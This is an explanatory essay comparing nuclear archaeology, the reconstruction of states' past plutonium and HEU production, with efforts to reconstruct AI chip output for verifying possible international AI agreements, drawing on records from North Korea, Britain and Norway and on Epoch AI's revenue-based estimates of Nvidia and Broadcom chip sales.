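# How Reconstructing AI Chip Output Differs from Reconstructing Fissile Material Production

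## What is being reconstructed in each case, and why would anyone do it?

Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of how much fissile material a state has made. Fissile material here means plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) usable in a nuclear weapon. Investigators study operating records and physical traces in reactors, enrichment plants and waste, and use the result to check a government's account of its stock. Much of the production they study took place during the Cold War, in plants that have since shut down.

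Since 2023, some AI governance researchers have proposed a similar account for AI chips, the data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, that companies use to train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit how anyone may use large numbers of these chips, each would want to know how many exist and who holds them. No such treaty is in force, so the inspections these researchers describe remain proposals.

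Both efforts try to reconstruct how much was made of the ingredient that is hardest to produce. Steve Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, the paper that proposed the field, called plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) by far the most difficult and expensive part of a nuclear weapon to produce. AI developers similarly depend on highly specialised chips, usually clustered in large data centres. This is why the *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, starts with tracking chips. Chips have to be made in a factory, while anyone can copy a trained model in minutes.

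### Why counting the stock is not enough

An inspector who weighs the plutonium in a government's vault learns how much is there, but not whether the government has a second vault. Fetter worried that a state might join a disarmament agreement but hold back enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case". Other states, fearing this, might refuse to disarm further.

In 1992, North Korea gave its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It declared a single campaign, in 1990, to extract plutonium from damaged fuel rods, and showed inspectors the product. A 2024 article, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, reports that this plutonium contained 2.4% of the isotope plutonium-240, while waste from the extraction plant indicated about 2.25%. A single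 campaign should have left one figure, so the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium without declaring it. Inspectors could not have learned this from the plutonium sample alone, without evidence about production.

An inspector of AI chips would face the same difficulty. MIRI suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, but these measures cover only the data centres on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, therefore treats it as a separate task to show that no one has secret data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations. The paper considers this important because a state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues may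 end up weaker, so states may refuse any limit they cannot check.

### The stock equation

The remedy in both fields is an independent estimate of how much anyone ever made. With that in hand, the inspector can do a sum:

**production − losses − uses − transfers = present stock**

Imports and purchases count toward production. The inventory difference is the gap between the stock implied by the records and the stock inspectors measure or count. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, calls this "material unaccounted for" and calculates it for one site over one period as opening stock plus increases, minus decreases, minus closing stock. The same formula covers a state's whole history if the period begins on the day its first reactor started, when the opening stock was zero.

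Suppose a state's records show that it produced 1,000 kg of plutonium, used 120 kg in test explosions, lost 50 kg to waste and gave 30 kg to an ally. According to those records, it should have 800 kg left. If inspectors weigh 784 kg, the inventory difference is 16 kg.

The usual measure of such a gap is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU. The invented state's 16 kg shortfall is therefore two significant quantities, or roughly enough plutonium for two bombs. The calculation doesn't show the cause of the shortfall. More plutonium may have gone into the waste than anyone recorded, the reactors may have made less than their operators calculated, or someone may have taken it.

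It also misses material that a state hides from both its production records and its declared stock, which matters more than the gap. If the same state secretly made another 100 kg, left that production out of the records and kept the metal in a second vault, the inventory difference would still be 16 kg, and the books would balance as well as an honest state's. The whole case for reconstruction is that only a production figure from a source the state does not control would expose the missing 100 kg.

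Records kept in good faith also have gaps. As of 2009 the United States held 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its own records implied, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. That is 300 significant quantities, and it is unclear whether any of the missing plutonium ever existed. Losses are hard to estimate, as US officials put the plutonium lost to waste at 3.4 tonnes in 1996 and later assessments raised this to 12.7 tonnes.

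The same article describes South Africa, where the IAEA carried out perhaps the most extensive reconstruction so far. South Africa had built a small arsenal, given it up and joined the treaty, and in 1992–93 it gave inspectors thousands of pages of records. But it knew rather little about how much uranium-235 remained in its enrichment waste. South Africa calculated that this made the expected HEU stock uncertain by 526 kg of uranium-235, or about 21 significant quantities. The actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that, and the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the plant's history, though it could not strictly rule out that more HEU existed. Inspectors called the HEU fully accounted for only after a remeasurement of the waste that took several years.

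*The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) argues that an inventory difference means little unless the production estimate behind it is accurate. The same arithmetic applies to chips. If a firm is thought to have bought 100,000 chips, scrapped 1,500 and resold 18,500, it should have 80,000, and inspectors who count 79,200 will ask about the other 800. As with fissile material, this comparison can miss part of the stock, because the firm may have bought more than 100,000.

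### How a state makes plutonium and HEU

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it. Miners dig uranium ore, mills concentrate it, and a fuel plant turns it into rods or slugs. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only the uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction.

In the reactor, uranium-235 atoms in the fuel split and release neutrons, which a moderator, often graphite, slows down. Some of the neutrons keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and becomes uranium-239, which decays within days through neptunium to plutonium-239. Fetter gives the yield as about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of reactor heat. A 100-megawatt reactor running at full power for 300 days would therefore make about 30 kg, a little under four significant quantities. Because plutonium production depends on the energy released, a reactor's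 power history is valuable evidence of how much plutonium it made.

At this stage the plutonium is still inside highly radioactive spent fuel. In a reprocessing plant, operators dissolve the fuel and chemically separate the plutonium from the uranium and fission products. The separated plutonium goes to a weapons plant or into storage, but a little stays in the pipes and some leaves with the waste.

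HEU is made in an enrichment plant, which uses gas centrifuges or the older method of gaseous diffusion to split natural uranium into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a depleted stream called tails. Uranium counts as HEU if it contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 93%.

### How companies make AI chips

Nvidia, AMD and Google design their AI chips and pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. Over a period of months, the foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

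The manufacturer cuts the finished wafer into dies, which are single pieces of patterned silicon. One AI chip may hold several dies. Nvidia's H100 has one large processor die, while its later B200 has two. Some dies fail their tests, so counting wafers is not enough to determine how many chips were made.

A processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a common base and seals them into one unit. When people count AI chips, they normally mean these packaged units.

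Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then fit the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine. A cloud company, an AI developer or a government buys the servers, sometimes through a distributor, and installs them in a data centre. The owner may later move them, rent out access to them, resell them or scrap them.

Chips also need a common unit, because a new AI chip may do several times the work of one a few years older, whereas one kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium is much like another. Analysts therefore convert different models into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's older A100 performs a little under a third as many operations per second as an H100 in the number format common in training, so 1,000 A100s come to roughly 300 H100e. The conversion depends on which measure of performance the analyst picks. Chips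 have no official threshold for alarm comparable to the significant quantity. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, but that is a choice of scope and much less precise than 8 kg.

### Where the two ideas came from

Fetter, then at the University of Maryland, published his proposal soon after the Soviet Union broke up. Wood and colleagues recall that people widely expected the United States and Russia to exchange declarations of the weapons material they had produced, followed by technical checks. Under Fetter's procedure, inspectors would first ask for a detailed production history and compare it with operating records of fuel loadings, reactor power and coolant temperatures. They would then compare those with less direct records, such as uranium purchases and electricity bills.

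He thought records alone would not be enough. He argued that a consistent false history is hard to invent, but that people who know the plant intimately could do it, and that computer files are easier to alter undetected than old ledgers. So he proposed two physical checks. First, inspectors can estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium output from the long-lived radioactive atoms that neutrons create in the permanent parts of its core (later researchers developed this into the graphite isotope ratio method). Second, they can measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in enrichment tails, which can show whether a plant was making reactor fuel or HEU.

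The expected exchange never fully happened. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* names only the United States and Britain as having published accounts of their military stocks and production, and finds no mention of nuclear archaeology in any state's declaration. Researchers have shown at real reactors that the reactor method works, but no nuclear-armed state appears to have used nuclear archaeology to reconstruct its whole production history, which is an important caveat to treating it as a model for AI.

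In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, studied how inspectors checked compliance with nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans, and compared this with verifying agreements on AI chips. He noted that verified accounts of high-end AI chips could help inspectors, much as verified accounts of uranium do. An appendix sketches how inspectors might check the chip accounts. His main models are the monitoring systems that states run under treaties in force, which track material as it moves. Reconstructing unmonitored past production is harder, and any AI agreement would face some of that difficulty because companies have already made and sold very large numbers of chips.

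Later proposals cover production in more detail, though none of their methods is as developed as the reactor physics. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry in which chipmakers would enter their production volumes, technical specifications and sales, under an international body perhaps modelled on the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that authorities collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for firms to document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, but leaves many details of tracking chip production to future work.

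### Four differences

Whether the nuclear experience is any guide depends on four ways in which chips are unlike plutonium.

One difference is who writes the records. A weapons programme kept its own records in secret, and inspectors get them from the state they are inspecting. A chip leaves records with its designer, foundry, memory maker, server maker and buyer, often in different countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. If so, as long as states buy from outsiders, inspectors can use outside records to reconstruct chip output, an advantage Fetter never had with fissile material.

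Physical traces seem to make nuclear production easier to reconstruct than AI chip output. Neutrons change a reactor core as they pass through it, and centrifuge plants release telltale particles that inspectors can detect at some distance. Baker saw no obvious equivalent of those particles for AI.

Plutonium in process is a liquid or a powder, and the IAEA expects a non-zero inventory difference at plants that handle it, because no measurement is perfect. Where material comes as separate identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero. Chips are also separate units, but there are millions of them, which makes an exact count difficult.

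Finally, weapons plutonium mostly stayed inside the guarded complex of the state that made it, whereas companies make AI chips to sell, and buyers can resell them or ship them abroad. Even an exact figure for world chip production would not show whose data centres the chips are in.

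## Who writes the records: one government or many companies?

A record is a good check on someone only if that person could not freely write or alter it. A tax inspector who suspects a shopkeeper of hiding sales learns little from the shopkeeper's own ledger but may learn a lot from his wholesaler's invoices, because the wholesaler wrote them for its own accounts and had no reason to help him. The same holds for a state that has promised to declare all its plutonium or all its AI chips. If the state wrote all the records, inspectors can check whether they agree with one another, but a careful forger will have made them consistent.

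Weapons programmes, which wrote their own logs and then classified them, come close to this worst case. Britain's account of its military plutonium shows that such records can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. According to *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2000), staff recorded each movement of material between sites, so reviewers could compare delivery records from Sellafield, which separated the plutonium, with surviving receipts at Aldermaston, the weapons site. Deliveries came to about 16.8 tonnes. After the reviewers subtracted everything that had later left Aldermaston, the records implied a stock of 3.2 tonnes, but the actual stock was 3.5 tonnes. The ministry's full report, *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, puts the excess at 0.29 tonnes, or about 36 significant quantities. The ministry attributed the discrepancy to poor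 and missing records from the 1950s and early 1960s.

Comparing deliveries with receipts is a good way to catch mistakes. It is a poor way to catch a government in a lie, because both sites answered to the same government. The plutonium that Britain sent abroad is an exception. Between 1960 and 1979 about 5.4 tonnes, nearly a third of everything delivered to Aldermaston, went to the United States under a barter arrangement, and the US Department of Energy has published the transfer too. To hide that plutonium, Britain would have needed American help. (The Americans did publish with the ministry's agreement, so they were not a wholly independent witness.)

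Governments also control who may read the records. In January 2005 the US Department of Energy refused to release any of a draft history of American HEU production, and it relented only after an appeal, according to its 2006 letter. Britain's ministry has withdrawn some nuclear weapons files from general access at the National Archives while it reassesses them, according to its notice *Review of nuclear archive records*.

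### North Korea's 18,000 pages

On 8 May 2008 North Korean officials gave about 18,000 pages of nuclear records to Sung Kim, who directed Korean affairs at the US State Department. The department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) describes them as operating records for the five-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. They went back to 1986, and the department expected them to cover all three campaigns in which North Korea had separated plutonium. They included daily logs, production notes and receipts, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*. After a first look, Kim said they "appear to be a complete set" (The Washington Times, 2008).

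A complete set of records can still be false. North Korea told US officials in November 2007 that it had produced about 30 kg of plutonium, but its formal declaration in June 2008 reportedly gave 37 kg. US estimates reportedly ranged from a low of 35–40 kg to a high of 50–60 kg. The gap between 37 and 60 kg is nearly three significant quantities, and the logs alone could not resolve it because the government that made the declaration had also supplied them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought inspectors could reach a high degree of confidence about North Korea's output, but said they would also need to measure the isotopes in the fuel waste and find out how much plutonium had stuck in the plant's equipment.

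They never got that access. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013), a report for the US Congress, describes how the talks failed. In October 2008, US officials announced that North Korea had agreed to let samples leave the country for analysis. Part of the deal was only verbal, and North Korea then denied agreeing to any sampling. A meeting in December ended without agreement on verification, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the international monitors. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) reports that little is publicly known about the outcome of the effort to check the records.

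US analysts found traces of HEU on the pages themselves, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Reuters' *New doubts seen on NKorean nuclear plan*. North Korea, which denied having an enrichment programme at the time, probably never meant to hand over this evidence. *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, describes how US agencies then disagreed about what the traces meant. The Defense Intelligence Agency relied on a single particle, which it judged to be about three and a half years old and therefore too young to have arrived on equipment that Pakistan had supplied in the early 1990s. The Energy Department called that particle an outlier and thought the Pakistani equipment could still be the source. Lewis doubted that anyone could date such a young particle that precisely.

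### Reconstructing a reactor's history from its logbooks

Reistad and colleagues examined how much an inspector could learn from operating records if the operator cooperated. The reactor they studied, JEEP II, is about as easy a case as an inspector could hope for. It was a two-megawatt civilian research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018 with no changes to its core or fuel design.

They first considered how someone might misuse a reactor of this size. An operator could make plutonium without declaring it, divert spent fuel, or irradiate undeclared material in the core. So the most important records were those of the reactor's power, the arrangement of the core, and the movement of fuel in and out. They then went through the archive with an experienced member of staff, without whom they would have struggled to understand some entries. The archive contained handwritten logbooks,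 which operators filled in at least once an hour, rolls of chart paper, and digital files from newer instruments.

To check the records for consistency, they compared readings from two kinds of instrument over a week in early 2010. Thermometers measured the heavy water as it entered and left the core. When the water flows at a constant rate, the difference between the two temperatures is proportional to the reactor's power, and at full power it was 6.15°C. Detectors called ionisation chambers measured radiation around the reactor tank, which also rises and falls with power. The temperature record was on paper and the radiation record was digital. Both show the reactor at full power on 6 February except for six shutdowns. Anyone who wanted to hide a run would have had to alter both records in the same way, and the handwritten log as well.

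The next step was to turn hours of operation into energy. Over the seven days the reactor released 9.36 megawatt-days of heat, about 67% of the 14 it would have released at its full power of two megawatts. A reactor built to make plutonium would have produced roughly 9 grams that week, by Fetter's rule of about one gram per megawatt-day. Inspectors would add up the energy released between refuellings, then use a computer model of the core to calculate how much plutonium had built up in each fuel assembly. Reistad and colleagues built such a model for JEEP II, though they have reconstructed only parts of the reactor's 52-year history.

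They also wanted to make any later changes to the records detectable. For one of the digital files, they published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if any character in the file does. Future inspectors can use it to confirm that nobody has edited the file since July 2021, but not that the file was genuine in 2010. For older paper records, forensic examiners can check whether the ink was on sale at the supposed date and how much it has aged. They can also look for dents the pen left in the sheets underneath, which special equipment can detect up to seven layers down. A forger with a stock of old paper might pass some of these tests.

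Reistad and colleagues concede that inspectors would probably turn back to physical samples if reasonable doubts about the records remained. This is a serious limit. A fault in the thermometers would not affect the radiation detectors, or vice versa, but a single institute owned both and kept both sets of records, as a single state would in a weapons programme. The method makes lying laborious, but a state could avoid that work by saying that the records had been lost, a possibility the paper raises in a footnote.

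### What foreign suppliers knew

Some nuclear programmes got equipment from abroad. North Korea had a research reactor from the Soviet Union, and Nikitin says it also relied partly on foreign purchases to build the Yongbyon reactor. In June 2002 it bought 150 tons of aluminium tubes from Russia. According to the news agency Trend, the purchase was a key reason US intelligence analysts concluded the next month that North Korea had begun a large programme to enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a newly built enrichment plant. A sale as large as that of the tubes normally leaves contracts and shipping papers in the seller's country, where the buyer can't get at them.

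The tubes were evidence that North Korea was trying to build centrifuges, but they gave very little indication of how much HEU it made. That depended on how many machines worked, for how long, and how the operators ran them, and only North Korea had those records. Foreign suppliers of a nuclear programme can usually provide evidence of what a state was able to make, whereas suppliers of AI chips can provide evidence of the chips themselves, because they sell the finished product.

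### The paper trail of a chip

The table below lists the documents that companies and officials normally create as a chip moves from the factory to a data centre. The last column shows who would have to take part in a lie for the records to stay consistent.

| Link | Typical documents | What they attest | Who would have to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Sales contracts and service logs for chipmaking machines | Which factories can make advanced chips, and roughly on what scale | Toolmaker and chip factory |
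| Foundry | Wafer orders, batch records, invoices | How many wafers of each design it processed | Foundry, designer and packager |
| Memory maker | Invoices and delivery notes for HBM | How many memory stacks it sold, and to whom | Memory maker, its customer and the packager |
| Packager | Intake, test and shipping records | How many finished chips passed their tests | Packager, designer, foundry and memory maker |
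| Designer | Orders to the foundry, sales invoices, serial numbers | How many chips of each model it sold, and to whom | Designer and its customers, or else its auditors must miss the gap |
| Server builder | Parts lists, serial numbers, delivery notes | Which chips went into which servers, and who received them | Server builder, designer and buyer |
| Customs office | Export and import declarations | What a trader said was in a shipment, its value and its destination | Often only the trader, unless an officer opens the box |
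| Buyer | Purchase orders, payments, list of assets | How many chips it paid for and still owns | Buyer and seller |

Suppose a government has bought 1,000 servers with eight chips in each and wants to hide all 8,000 chips. It can easily delete them from its own list of assets. But the server builder still has delivery notes and a payment in its bank account, and the chip designer has a record of selling the builder the chips. If the builder deletes its sale to protect the government, it will have bought 8,000 more chips than it can account for. It might invent another customer, but inspectors could visit that customer and ask to see the servers. Everyone with records of the shipment would therefore have to take part in the lie.

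Anyone who joins it might also talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, and lists chip production among the subjects they could help with.

It also helps that companies made most of these records to get paid and to satisfy auditors and tax offices. A seller who left out a large order would have had to explain where the money came from. This reasoning is weaker for chips that may have gone to China after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips there. The restrictions gave some traders a motive to misstate what they were shipping or where.

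### The argument from fewer than 20 factories

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the most direct case for relying on the supply chain, starting from how hard it would be to find a secret data centre from outside. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the paper cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Most data centre power goes to work other than AI. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites, which would let a state split its hidden chips into clusters of a few thousand.

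The newest AI chips, on the other hand, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Inspectors at those plants could follow each chip from production to a data centre. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the plants need to print the finest circuit patterns. The paper argues that governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking these machines, unless someone found another way to make the chips.

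This is a good argument for chips that have not been made yet, but the paper expresses much less confidence about the millions already in use. It identifies no central tracking of them beyond public estimates, which are often very uncertain. Governments would have to find these chips through owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, with some help from the small number of producers. Lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

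The small number of plants still makes past production easier to reconstruct, since inspectors would have few archives to search. But a plant's books record wafers rather than finished chips, and they may not show which country the chips ended up in.

### How independent are the outside records?

Companies keep their order books confidential because a rival could learn a lot from the prices and quantities. A treaty inspector would need either the company's consent or a law compelling the company to open its files, and the government that could pass such a law may itself be under inspection.

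For this reason, the same invoice can be a third-party record in one inspection and not in another. When inspectors check a Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips in servers from Dell, China does not control most of the paper trail. An inspection of the United States would be very different, because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Dell, Supermicro and the memory maker Micron are all American companies, and US customs is an arm of the government under inspection. The main outside witnesses would be TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands. Officials in Beijing might reasonably ask whether companies in three places with close ties to Washington count as neutral. The reverse problem would arise if China bought from its own state-controlled chip makers, whose records would be no more independent than a reactor's log.

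The number of links in the table also somewhat overstates how many organisations write the records. TSMC packages many of the chips it fabricates, so the foundry's and packager's records often belong to one company. Google designs TPUs and runs many of them in its own data centres, which makes it both designer and buyer. Eight kinds of document may come from only four or five organisations.

Even documents from separate organisations may repeat a single original. A server builder writes "1,000 servers" on a packing list, a freight company copies the number onto its own form, and a customs broker copies it again onto the import declaration. The three documents agree, but if the packing list is wrong, so are the other two. The Norwegian archive has the same weakness. Its operators copied instrument readings into the logbook by hand, so inspectors can use the logbook to detect later changes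 to an instrument's file, but not to check whether the instrument was accurate. Inspectors should give more weight to records that would differ from the first one if it were false. HBM delivery records are a good example, because the memory maker counted the stacks itself as they left its factory.

All these documents list a buyer, but that buyer may be a front for someone else or may rent the chips to users who don't appear on any invoice.

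### How long do the records last?

Some nuclear records have been lost over the decades, and others were incomplete from the start. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* reports that Britain destroyed many records from the early years of its programme, and that some of the surviving figures have no units of mass. The United States collected only limited accounting data until 1970. At JEEP II, a Norwegian research reactor, Reistad and colleagues found no regulation specifying how long the operator had to keep its historical records. The reactor's chart rolls were on a shelf labelled with an instruction to discard them after five years. About 75 rolls survive, some with badly faded ink.

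Old records can also mislead people who no longer know how to read them. A report on Dounreay, a British nuclear site, suggested that 170 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing there between 1965 and 1968. A government review found no loss, according to Modern Power Systems' *No evidence of loss found*. Someone had misunderstood the accounting terms in the 30-year-old files.

Not all military records are in this state. Reistad and colleagues cite reports that the operating records of many, if not all, US plutonium production reactors still exist. A weapons programme has a reason to keep its records and secure archives to store them in. Companies keep many of their commercial papers because the law requires them to do so for a set period.

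Legal retention periods for chip records are short. US export rules have long required exporters to keep transaction records for five years from the export or from any later re-export they know about. Taiwan's Business Entity Accounting Act, which covers TSMC, requires companies to keep vouchers such as invoices and receipts for at least five years, and account books and financial statements for at least ten, starting after they close their accounts for the year. Nvidia began selling the A100 in 2020, so in most cases both five-year periods have already run out for the first of those chips. TSMC must still have its ledgers for that year, but they may show only an amount and a customer's name, not the model and quantity an inspector would want.

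Companies may well keep their files for longer than the law demands, especially now that storage is cheap. But outsiders cannot count on this, and digital files need regular upkeep to stay readable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have authorities collect several years of past sales records, which will be possible only if the companies still have them. Governments could order chip companies now to preserve their production and sales records, years before governments agree on who may inspect them. The order would cost little. The paperwork for the first H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, starts to pass its five-year limits in 2027.

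## How is chip output calculated from revenue and component supply?

Chip companies keep their order books private, but publicly traded ones publish their revenue. An outsider can estimate how many chips a company sold by dividing its chip revenue by the approximate price per chip. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset explains how Epoch, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, does this for several large chip designers.

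The nearest nuclear calculation starts from a reactor's power and operating time, and applies Fetter's rule for the yield:

**200 megawatts × 250 days × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 50 kg of plutonium**

Here is the same kind of sum for chips, with rounded figures for one year's sales of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200):

**$75 billion ÷ $28,000 per chip = 2.7 million chips**

Each calculation uses a conversion factor to turn a recorded quantity into an output. The reactor factor, one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, comes from physics. It varies somewhat with the reactor's design and how long the fuel stays inside, but inspectors can calculate that variation. The $28,000 figure is an estimate of the chip price that Nvidia and its customers negotiate privately. That price changes by quarter and by customer, so estimating it is much of the work.

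### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports its data centre revenue, split into compute, which includes the chips, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI mostly ignores networking. In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. A little of that came from software and rented computing, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99%. At 97%, hardware revenue was about $99 billion.

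The next step is to divide this revenue among chip models, because Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales of each one. The evidence comes mostly from what its executives tell investors. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, brought in about $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025. About 13% of revenue in 2024 came from China, where Nvidia was selling the H20, a Hopper chip heavily weakened to comply with US export rules. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwell and $13 billion for the H20 leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200.

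Epoch AI uses a price range of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024, with a central value of about $28,000. The central value gives the 2.7 million chips above. The same revenue would mean 3 million chips at $25,000 each, or 2.3 million at $32,000. Epoch AI's full calculation goes quarter by quarter, but the quarterly figures in its *ai chip production* table also add up to about 2.7 million for 2024.

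The researchers' simulation picks a price at random from the range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval. For the last quarter of 2024, the central estimate is 681,000 Hopper chips, with an interval of 580,000 to 797,000.

The interval is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. If the price range is too high for all of 2024, the chip count will be too low in every quarter, and adding the quarters together won't cancel the error.

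### What does an H100 cost?

Published prices for the H100 vary a lot. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put it between $25,000 and $40,000. That September, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, as saying that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000 after a recent price cut. Public listings that Epoch AI collected came to about $35,000 per chip, but the listings were for complete servers.

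Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue by the price of a bare chip overcounts chips when Nvidia sells whole servers, because some of that revenue comes from other parts. One cost breakdown put an eight-chip H100 server at 38% more than the price of its chips alone. The overcount is probably small, though. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers themselves, so Nvidia earns nothing from many of the other parts. A 2023 estimate implies that other server parts made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for this.

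Prices also vary with supply and demand. The model uses an H100 price of $27,000–35,000 for 2023, when the chips were reportedly in short supply, and $22,000–30,000 for 2025. In 2024 Nvidia introduced the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. The extra memory may have added about $4,000 to the price, but Nvidia never published how many of each chip it sold.

Large customers can pay less than small ones. Microsoft reportedly pays around $10,000 for AMD's MI300X, the bottom of Epoch AI's $10,000–15,000 range for that chip. Each new generation also needs a new price estimate. Nvidia has begun shipping its next chips, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from them by the end of its quarter in July 2026. Nvidia's accounts therefore could not yet be used to estimate Rubin's average price.

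### Checking the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion through October 2025, not counting China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue attributes about $126 billion to Hopper. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, which is close to Huang's number, but 5 million at $25,000, which he is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million.

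Some of the $26 billion gap may come from rounding, since both of Huang's figures are very round. Some may be revenue from server parts. The model also leaves out sales of the L40, a lower-grade data centre chip, so any revenue from it ends up in the Hopper total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, which is far too little to fill the gap. The model may also assign too little revenue to other generations, although Nvidia's comments on those splits were fairly specific. Epoch AI doesn't settle which explanation is right.

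Huang also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell chip has two processor dies, so his figure equals 3 million chips. Adding his 6 million to the 4 million Hoppers would give 10 million chips instead of 7 million, an overcount of 43%. A treaty declaration would have to specify whether it counts dies or chips.

The table compares the corrected disclosures with the model's totals.

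| Sales to October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The combined totals agree well, but only because the model's overestimate of Hoppers offsets its underestimate of Blackwells. Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell shortfall, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.08 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million.

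The model may have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but that probably doesn't fully explain the Blackwell shortfall either. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth about $8 billion, which at the model's prices would buy only about 200,000 Blackwells, less than half of the missing 460,000. The estimated Blackwell prices are therefore probably too high as well, a possibility Epoch AI also raises.

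The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug in their code, which had made the count too low by using higher prices for 2024–2025 than they intended. Fixing it apparently raised the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had started.

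This is a sensible way to reach a best estimate, because Huang is in a position to know how many chips his company has sold. But an inspector checking whether Huang was telling the truth couldn't cite the 4.3 million as confirmation, because his claim helped produce it. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test, because the model missed by 15% and Epoch AI left that discrepancy in place. Even that test isn't fully independent, because the revenue figures also come from Nvidia, although auditors examine its accounts.

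### Google and Amazon

Nvidia's output is fairly easy to calculate because it sells its chips to other companies and reports the revenue. AMD does too, but its accounts combine AI chips with its other data centre processors, so Epoch AI has to work from occasional remarks, such as AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. It buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that does the detailed physical design and orders the manufacturing from TSMC, so Broadcom's revenue can replace Nvidia's in the calculation. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion.

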